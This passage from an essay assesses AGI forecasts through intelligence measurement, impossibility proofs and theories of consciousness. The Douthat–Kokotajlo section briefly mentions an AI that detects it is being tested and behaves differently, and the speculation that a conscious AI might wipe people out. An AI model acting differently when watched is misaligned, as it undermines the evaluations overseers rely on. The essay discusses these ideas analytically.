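Pinker could accept this and still say that there are as many intelligences as tasks. His argument therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent, but it does undermine predictions of when it will arrive that rely on average scores. Suppose the best experts score 100 on each of ten abilities, and an AI system scores 110 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth. Its average is 103, which is above the experts'. If the nine scores rise by ten points a year and the tenth by two, the average rises by 9.2 points a year, but the system still needs 30 years to match the experts on all ten abilities.

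Alexander accepts that AI is uneven in this way, but replies that if it keeps improving, it will eventually beat people even at what it does worst. That is true if its weakest abilities keep improving too, but "eventually" could mean two years or thirty.

Pinker and Alexander disagree about less than their letters suggest. Pinker no longer denies that language models have become surprisingly capable, and Alexander's argument doesn't require a superintelligence to be omniscient. They mainly disagree about whether broad improvement in the past is good evidence about abilities that no model has yet shown. Alexander thinks it is, because nobody has given a compelling reason to expect a ceiling at any particular level. Pinker wants to know what mechanism would do the new task. More horsepower will get a car up a steeper hill but not across a lake, and someone who knew only the horsepower figures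 couldn't predict that.

### One factor behind many scores

Alexander's best evidence that AI models are improving generally is that their abilities rise together. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He says researchers have found a similar general factor in rats, and across species of primates and birds.

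To get a sense of what 80% means, imagine ten tests in which every pair has the same correlation, r. The largest single factor then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + 9r)/10

A share of 80% requires a correlation of about 0.78, so a model that does well on one test nearly always does well on the others.

But finding a strong factor doesn't show what causes it. If a researcher measured vocabulary, long-jump distance and shoe size in children aged 5 to 15, one factor would account for most of the variation, and it would be age. Kearns argues that the main factor in language models' test scores is similarly a proxy, largely for the size of the model, including in the study that Alexander cites. He built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, which affect its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. When he fitted it to results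 from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and his statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Kearns's work is a master's thesis from 2025 and doesn't cover the newest models.

Alexander could accept all this, since he thinks an AI's intelligence depends on its parameters and training data. Someone who predicts that a six-year-old will read better and jump further at ten will almost always be right, even without knowing what reading and jumping have in common. The same method fails for a thirty-year-old, who probably won't jump any further at thirty-four. If size raises the scores, abilities that depend on size should keep improving as long as developers keep making models larger. But the factor doesn't show which abilities depend on size beyond those measured by the tests that produced it.

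### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed replacing the single number with a profile. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
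- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system can do, so a machine can have a good memory without storing anything the way a brain does.

Burnell and colleagues would first give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks would be private so the system could not have memorised them, and independent auditors would check them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of these people it beats. If it falls below the median on even one faculty, the researchers would expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work.

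Few people would meet this standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Such abilities tend to be correlated in people, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. Most people therefore have a "significant weakness" by this measure, though most of them are able to hold a job.

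Comparing a system with a representative sample of people is too easy a test for superintelligence. A superintelligence has to beat the best experts, and such a sample will contain hardly any of them. If one adult in a million is a leading mathematician, a sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample would cover the full range of human ability. Once a system has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile can't go any higher.

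The researchers have not yet published results for any real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that it is not yet known how each faculty relates to performance at work. Their framework makes the problem of construct validity easier to study but does not remove it. Psychologists have long experience of checking whether a task measures attention, but they still disagree about what intelligence is.

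### Zenil's test of compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London wanted a test that did not use people as the standard. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that most tests check whether a machine behaves like an intelligent human, which isn't necessarily the same as being intelligent. His team published a test in *Nature Communications* that treats superintelligence as a perfect ability to find the key features of data and predict whatever is predictable.

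The idea comes from the mathematical theory of randomness. For any sequence x, the theory defines:

K(x) = the length of the shortest computer program that prints x

A very short program can produce a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 by printing "01" five hundred times. For a thousand coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results. The digits of pi pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, as coin tosses do, but a short program can produce any number of them. An ideal predictor would find that program and get every later digit right, but it could only guess at the coin tosses. Zenil thinks of science as this kind of compression, in which astronomers replace long records of planetary positions with a simple model that predicts where the planets will be.

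Zenil's team tested leading AI models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on abstracting a model from data, solving inverse problems (working back from a result to what produced it), and predicting and generating short sequences. Newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers are tuning their models to do well on tests designed around human intelligence. But he also says that language models have come further by pattern matching than he expected.

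The mathematics limits what such a test can show. No program can calculate K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x, for every sequence, so testers have to approximate it. That length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters it by no more than a fixed amount, which is trivial for a sequence of a million digits but could matter a great deal for a short one. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if the rule is doubling. But these are also the greatest numbers of regions a circle can have when straight lines join every pair of one, two, three, four and five points on its edge, and the next number under that rule is 31. A tester who expects 32 has assumed that doubling is the simpler rule.

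Although scores on Zenil's tasks have declined, recent models have become much better at research mathematics. Nautilus mentions an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years. Zenil suspects that newer models only seem more intelligent, but another possibility is that success at his tasks has little to do with success at mathematics. He attributes the mathematical results to systems that connect language models to symbolic reasoning tools. If so, the results depend partly on those tools.

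### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

This problem became obvious with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that resemble small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and how to win. The puzzles are meant to test whether a system can learn something new. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best AI score at the March release was about 0.5%. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

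The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. A harness may also control how much of the earlier play the model can see, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the model discovers on the fifth move that red squares are deadly, and the harness has dropped that discovery by the fiftieth, the model may have to learn it again. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is not specific to any developer, and the 99.9% score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage this information.

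Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Neither score is the true one. The standard score is better for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is more useful for estimating what OpenAI can achieve with it, since OpenAI can use whatever software works best. But a forecaster who drew a single curve from 0.5% to 99.9% would credit the model with progress that came partly from the harness.

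OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra saturates the test, but the foundation does not claim that the model is AGI. The foundation's caution seems right, because a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A model can apparently learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and still be unable to do office work. The March score of 0.5% was an equally poor guide to future ability, since models learned to play such games within six months.

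### A measure or a list of tasks

Forecasters can avoid many of these difficulties by defining their milestones by the work AI can perform, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the AI Futures Project do. Pinker's objection doesn't apply to such milestones, since a bundle of separate mechanisms that did all the work would meet them.

A list of tasks defines what AI would have to do, but to predict when it will, forecasters also need something they can measure now that is related to the tasks AI can't yet do. This measure need not be intelligence. Car insurers can charge young drivers more without a theory of recklessness because they have accident records for millions of drivers. AI forecasters have far fewer records. They can check whether test scores predict success at real tasks that some models complete and others fail, as Epoch AI and OpenAI have started to do. But no model has yet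 replaced a company's researchers, so nobody knows what score such a model would get.

Counting the tasks that AI can do isn't reliable either, because developers may have automated the easy ones first. No one can list "virtually every intellectual task", so whoever makes the list has to choose a sample and needs evidence that it represents the rest, which is again a question of validity. A list of a hundred office tasks that a computer can mark, for example, would leave out deciding which project to cancel.

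A forecaster doesn't need a measure of intelligence to predict how models will do over the next few months on tasks similar to those already tested. But a forecaster who predicts superintelligence needs a reason to think the same methods will also work on tasks nobody has tested. Alexander's reason is that models have improved at almost everything so far. This is real evidence, but most of it comes from work that is easy to score. Forecasters could strengthen it by choosing jobs that current models do badly and that only an experienced person can judge, then using test scores to predict when later models will do them well. They wouldn't need a theory of intelligence to check those predictions.

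## Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically out of reach

Some critics argue that mathematics already rules the forecasts out, a stronger claim than that the forecasters lack a theory. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues claim to have proved that no learning method can produce human-like AI in a realistic amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to reproduce. If either argument is sound, the rising test scores must level off short of AGI.

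### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. The table compares two methods for solving a problem of size n on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. One takes n³ steps and the other takes 2ⁿ, the number of possible settings of n on/off switches.

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
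| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 200 | 8 milliseconds | 5 × 10⁴³ years |

In the last column, even a computer a million times faster would need 40 million years when n is 100. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, it is intractable.

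It is often hard to prove that no fast method exists for a problem. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but filling in an enormous one seems to require trying a vast number of possibilities. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class whose solutions are easy to check (Quanta Magazine, 2023). If the two classes are the same, there are fast methods for solving giant sudokus and for breaking modern encryption. Most experts think the classes are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

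Van Rooij and her colleagues prove that a certain learning problem is NP-hard. Their conclusion that it is intractable therefore assumes that P and NP are different. Strictly, it requires a slightly stronger assumption that also covers methods that make random choices. Few computer scientists would object to either assumption.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

The argument appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI on examples of human behaviour, and they make the job as easy as they can. Ingenia has error-free data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a kind of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. They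 reason that if the job is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

They call the job AI-by-Learning. Ingenia is given two things:

- a way of drawing examples from D, a distribution of situations paired with what people do in them
- a number K, the greatest length of program that Ingenia has room to store

Ingenia has to find a program no longer than K. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm A that it runs must satisfy this condition:

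Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random from D and written as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complicated situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that A does something human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left side must exceed that probability.

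This requirement is very weak. Suppose that 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, so a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. The margin ε(n) only has to be "non-negligible", which means that for large n it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. If n is 100 and d is 2, the margin is 1/10,000, and an AI that acts like a human 25.01% of the time qualifies. The same rule applies to δ(n), so Ingenia could fail in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts and still qualify.

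### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction to show that even this is intractable. They show that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can draw examples that each consist of a string x of n digits and a label y, which is either 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of these statements is true:

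1. Some efficient program of length k or less predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of length k or less predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. (Its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and the extra term soon becomes tiny.)

The task is to decide which statement is true. Encryption shows why this is hard. Suppose each label is one digit of the result of encrypting x with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, so the first statement is true. To anyone without the key, the labels look just like coin tosses. If the key is 128 binary digits long, there are 2¹²⁸ keys to try. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable in general.

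Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on the examples many times to get many candidate programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

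If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find one that beats chance. Even if M succeeds only once in 100 runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no short program beats chance, M can't find one. The answer is therefore almost always right, and every step is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

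They conclude from the theorem that any AI engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general capacity such as reasoning or language. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only because people test them too gently. They also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by building the capacities one at a time, because a quick way to fit them together would be a quick way to build the whole.

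### Arbitrary data and human data

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof establishes something different from what van Rooij and colleagues claim. Guerzhoy points out that D starts out as the distribution of human behaviour. But in the proof, M has to work on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which need have nothing to do with people. The appendix to the original paper requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists have known roughly since the 1980s. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on encrypted digits would be consistent with the theorem and would be enough for Ingenia.

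Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers can already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs" changes nothing in the mathematics, so the proof would show that learning to label them is intractable. But neural networks have been labelling them successfully since 2012. To answer the objection that the networks were just lucky, he adds that the proof would also rule out a trivial task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

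Guerzhoy argues that it is a mistake to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is. His example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether each statement in a list can be made true or false so that a set of conditions is met. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if each condition mentions only two statements, a fast method always works. Anyone who claims that a particular SAT problem is intractable therefore has to give a reason specific to that problem. Human behaviour is also a particular case, with a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar.

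Many practical problems seem easier than the worst case. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances in computing now provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

However, structure helps only if the learning method can exploit it. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*, a news report from March 2026, describes a category of games, some of them remarkably simple, on which the training method used to master Go fails. So how complicated a task looks to people makes it hard to tell whether a method will learn it. Guerzhoy makes a related point about inductive bias, the kinds of pattern that a method finds easily. The type of network that first did well on ImageNet has a bias that suits photographs. According to a 2024 report on the website Neerlandistiek about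 a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases. People can follow almost any set of instructions with a pen and paper, so they could encrypt a message by hand, and no learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written working, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner will fail, but that isn't very interesting, because another person without the key would fail too.

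Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Learning it might be intractable, but proving or disproving that would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

### The later defence

Van Rooij has defended the theorem by pointing out that it covers only distributions that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. This restriction is reasonable because cognitive scientists generally assume that people can do only what their limited brains can compute in a realistic time, an assumption that *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. But the restriction doesn't exclude much. As Guerzhoy says, it still allows distributions full of garbled strings that people would hardly ever produce. It also allows encrypted digits, which a computer can generate very quickly.

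In 2026 van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest repeated the theorem's conclusion in an article for psychologists, warning them not to treat AI systems as minds, as theories of the mind, or as a way of automating cognitive science. They do not answer the objection about arbitrary data. Radboud University's news item about the article quotes their comparison of AI models with tide tables, which predict the tides without explaining them. They are right that a model could predict what people do without explaining why they do it. But a harbourmaster can still use a tide table to bring a ship in safely, and a company that buys an AI model to do its accounts doesn't need it to explain how accountants think.

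Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from the existence of people. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, although few computer scientists do.

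This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It applies less directly to Ingenia, because evolution never had to learn anyone's behaviour from examples. Children do have to learn from examples, and they learn to talk in a few years. But they start with brains that evolution has shaped for the purpose, and nobody knows whether engineers have found an equally good starting point.

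### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith deny something that van Rooij and colleagues were willing to grant, which is that the right training data could exist. For human conversation, they write, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, quotes this while arguing against their book. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

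1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict how a complex system will behave.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. AGI is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one whose next step depends on more than its last step or two, and which can't be described by averages without losing important information. Conversation fits this description. A remark may refer to a joke from last year, and the usual answer to "How are you?" may be wrong at a funeral. They also say that an approximate model of such a system is bound to fail because its errors grow exponentially. For example, if an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, it will be as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps.

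Rapaport answers that "cannot" could mean either that nobody knows how to model a complex system or that doing so is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, and compare their claim to Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they don't offer a proof of their own. They argue that each existing method falls short, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as physicists who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

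That reply does little to support the forecasters, because the possibility of new mathematics is no reason to expect AGI by 2030 or any other date. Rapaport's better point is that AGI may not need a perfect model of the brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means working the same way it does, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list of names by quite different procedures. He says most AI researchers aim only at simulation.

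Rapaport doesn't think the results have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but he thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith also worry that a machine might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that a person under pressure might do that too.

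The growth of errors also matters less on this view. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but their models can generate a realistic day of Parisian weather. Similarly, an AI lawyer would have to give good advice, not predict what a particular human lawyer would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. That claim now looks wrong. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way. But he denied that ChatGPT understood what it wrote, and he expected that AGI would also require other methods, such as programming common sense explicitly.

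### Copying people and outperforming them

Both arguments are about copying human beings. In the Ingenia theorem, an AI succeeds when it does something that a person might do. By that standard, a chess program makes an error if it plays a move that no human would consider, even if the move wins the game. Forecasters don't require AI to act as a person might, since their milestones refer only to the work it can do.

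This difference seriously weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Chess programs beat grandmasters without emulating their brains, so human-level performance at a task doesn't always require emulation. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess is a narrow task, and they do reject the idea that AGI could be reached without emulating human intelligence. But then they need to show that other tasks require emulation, and the fact that the brain is a complex system doesn't show this. They also point out that any AI agent would have to cope with a world full of complex systems, but human experts have to cope with the same world, and the AI only has to do better than they do.

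The difference is less help against the Ingenia theorem. Suppose we change B_s from the things a human might do in a situation to everything at least as good as what the best expert would do. The proof still works, so learning to outperform people would also be intractable. But the result would have the same flaw, because it would show only that no method can learn expert behaviour in every conceivable world. Forecasters therefore need Guerzhoy's objection to answer the theorem, since it isn't enough to say that AI doesn't have to be human-like.

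They can't ignore human-likeness completely either, because some intellectual work depends on anticipating people. A negotiator has to guess how the other side will take an offer, and a teacher has to see why a pupil is confused. An AI that did "virtually every intellectual task" better than the best experts would have to do these things too. But it would only have to read people better than the best negotiators and teachers, who often get people wrong.

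If P and NP are different, no machine, however intelligent, could quickly find the shortest route through a thousand cities in every possible case. People can't do that either, so this limit wouldn't stop AI from surpassing them, but it is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could solve every problem.

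## Whether the forecasts depend on a theory of consciousness

Van Rooij and her colleagues accepted, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a kind of computation. Other critics don't accept this, and complain that forecasters of superintelligence assume that everything is physical and that minds arise from information processing, although science has no accepted account of how matter produces experience. *Escaping the Mind Machine*, a 2024 review in RealClearBooks, makes a similar complaint that people have got used to seeing the brain as a mechanism that produces consciousness and don't notice how little this explains.

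The complaint about science is fair, but a forecaster can hold an unproven theory of consciousness without relying on it, just as a bridge engineer can be wrong about the origin of the universe and still build a safe bridge. The forecasts depend on the theory only if it must be true for AI to do the predicted work.

### Physicalism and its rivals

Consciousness in this debate means experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defined a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A bat probably meets this definition, and a stone does not.

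J. J. C. Smart defended physicalism, the view that everything is physical, in "Sensations and Brain Processes" (1959). He argued that a sensation is a process in the brain, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. This doesn't settle whether a machine could have a mind, because the right kind of process might occur only in brains.

Functionalists go further and say that a state is mental because of what it does, so systems made of different materials could have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam proposed this in "Psychological Predicates" (1967). If pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature try to escape, an octopus can be in pain even though its nervous system is very unlike ours. Computational functionalism is the narrower claim that running the right program is enough for a mind. Anyone who expects ordinary computers to become conscious needs this claim or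 something close to it.

John Searle rejected it in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. In his theory, biological naturalism, brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food. Many people now use the term for the broader view that only living things can be conscious.

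Neuroscientists might explain exactly how a brain tells red from green and guides a hand to a ripe tomato, and still not explain why red looks like anything to the person reaching for it. David Chalmers called this the hard problem in "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness" (1995), and he thinks it shows that physicalism is false.

Whether someone is a physicalist doesn't determine whether they think machines could be conscious. Mind Matters' *Chalmers and Penrose Clash Over "Conscious Computers"* (2022) points out that Chalmers, who doesn't think consciousness can be reduced to anything physical, believes computers could have it. Searle thought consciousness was an ordinary part of biology but denied that any program could produce it.

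### Douthat's question and Kokotajlo's answer

Douthat told Kokotajlo that AI researchers assure him consciousness doesn't matter, because a program can work towards a goal without being self-aware, but then "they slip into the language of consciousness". He suggested two reasons why it might matter. An AI system that can't reflect on its own thinking may be unable to notice when it is making things up. And a conscious AI seems more likely to form its own view of its destiny, and to wipe people out, than one that only pursues research.

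Kokotajlo answered by distinguishing different meanings of "consciousness". One is behaviour, such as making plans and talking as if one had preferences, all of which he expects from superintelligent AI. Another is felt experience, or "true qualia", which he called a question for philosophers. He thought most of them would say that an AI with the right information-processing structures probably has it, though he added that this is controversial. He may have overstated the agreement, since only about 39% of academic philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

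The ability Douthat had in mind lies between these two. It is the ability to reflect on one's own thinking, and Kokotajlo expects training to produce it because hard tasks require it. If we add what other researchers had told Douthat, the answer becomes a dilemma:

1. Either consciousness has effects that intellectual work requires, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, training AI systems to do the work will produce it.
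3. If it doesn't, AI systems can do the work without it.
4. Either way, AI systems can do the work.

If this is sound, the slip that Douthat noticed is often harmless. A forecaster who says that an AI "realises" it is being tested may mean only that it detects the test and behaves differently. An AI also doesn't need conscious experience to be dangerous, since a computer worm can shut down a hospital without feeling anything. A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog (2024) calls it a "category mistake" to attribute thought to programs, but still warns that faster and more complex computation could be dangerous. The slip matters when a forecaster draws conclusions about what an AI feels from what it does, for example by predicting that it will suffer.

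### Where the dilemma can fail

The second step is the weak one, because training can only find abilities that the machine can have. For example, the one-weight model wx never learned to square numbers. If consciousness has effects that no computation can produce, digital computers will not acquire them, however useful those effects would be.

A critic who argues that superintelligence requires consciousness has to claim that consciousness affects what people do, that some intellectual work requires those effects, and that no program can get the same results in another way.

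The first is plausible, since people who say that a tooth hurts presumably say so because it does. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that handles vision, provide some evidence for the second. They can often point to objects that they say they can't see, but they make much less use of such objects than sighted people do. So in humans, awareness seems to go with ability. But the injury might destroy the experience and the ability separately, so this doesn't prove that the experience causes the ability.

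The third claim is the hardest to support. Claude's shared store of concepts already performs some of the functions that global workspace theory assigns to consciousness. Nobody knows whether Claude feels anything. But if ordinary training can produce these functions, a critic needs a reason to think that no computer could perform the rest.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Roger Penrose, a mathematician who won a Nobel Prize in physics, offered such a reason in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Imagine a machine that prints sentences, all of them true, and consider this one:

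*This machine will never print this sentence.*

The machine prints only truths, and the sentence would be false if the machine printed it. So the machine can never print it, and from this we can see that the sentence is true.

Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic that works in a similar way. Let F be any consistent set of rules for proving things, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and suppose that F covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply it. There is then a statement, G(F), that is true but that F can't prove. Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

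1. Suppose that mathematicians' understanding amounts to following some set of rules, F.
2. Mathematicians can see that their methods are sound, so they can see that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. But F can't prove G(F).
5. Their understanding therefore goes beyond F, which contradicts the first step.

Since this works for any F, Penrose concludes that no computer could have a mathematician's understanding. He thinks understanding requires consciousness, and that consciousness involves a physical process that can't be computed. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons produce consciousness.

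The standard reply, which Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier argument of this kind, is that the second step is unjustified. We could see that the sentence about the printing machine was true because we already knew the machine printed only truths. Nobody knows what rules a mathematician's brain follows, if it follows any, and the rules might be far too complicated to check. Mathematicians can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too.

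Penrose answers that he is concerned with what mathematicians accept after careful reflection, not with their occasional slips. But careful reflection can also fail. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives another reply, which holds even if Penrose is right about computers. If brains rely on some quantum process that can't be computed, engineers could build machines that use the same process. This is a reasonable defence of Chalmers's own claim that superintelligence will probably arrive within centuries. It doesn't defend predictions of superintelligence by 2028, because companies are training their models on ordinary digital computers.

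A better defence for those forecasters is that little of a mathematician's work consists of recognising statements like G(F). GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest section. Penrose can accept this result, since his argument doesn't rule out a computer that solves hard problems by following rules. But the result suggests that an AI can do advanced mathematics without the understanding he thinks it lacks.

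### Seth's case for biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that consciousness is computation, but he objects much less to the idea of machine intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which concerns whether it has experiences. He notes that Alan Turing kept these questions separate in 1950. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

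People tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in us. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It works in much the same way as a language model, but he has never heard anyone claim that it is conscious, presumably because it doesn't talk.

Seth's main argument against computational functionalism is that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines, but brains evolved without any need for this. In a brain, chemicals spread between cells, the timing of signals matters, and neurons have to keep themselves alive.

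Seth uses this to criticise a thought experiment popularised by Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. You would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that your experience would fade while you went on talking about it. This suggests that the material doesn't matter to consciousness. Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to make. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to deal with waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. This is a good objection to the thought experiment, but a poor one to machine intelligence, which doesn't require perfect copies of neurons.

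Seth also has a positive reason to link consciousness with life. He favours a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what is causing the signals it receives, and what we experience is its best guess. Some of these guesses are about the body's condition, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. They help keep the body alive, and Seth thinks we feel them as emotions and moods. Even single cells work to stay alive by continually rebuilding themselves, which computers do not do. Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that his is a minority view. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

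Finally, Seth argues that simulating something doesn't generally create it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get anything wet, and a simulated brain might have no experiences. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator does add. Seth would agree, because adding is a computation. The disagreement is over whether consciousness is one too.

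Seth largely accepts that intelligence is more like addition. Because intelligence is about doing things, he says, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing. He also raises the possibility that some kinds of intelligence depend on living tissue in ways that no computer could imitate well enough. But he doesn't name a job that would require such intelligence, so forecasters have no reason yet to change their dates.

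### Hart and the critique of mechanical materialism

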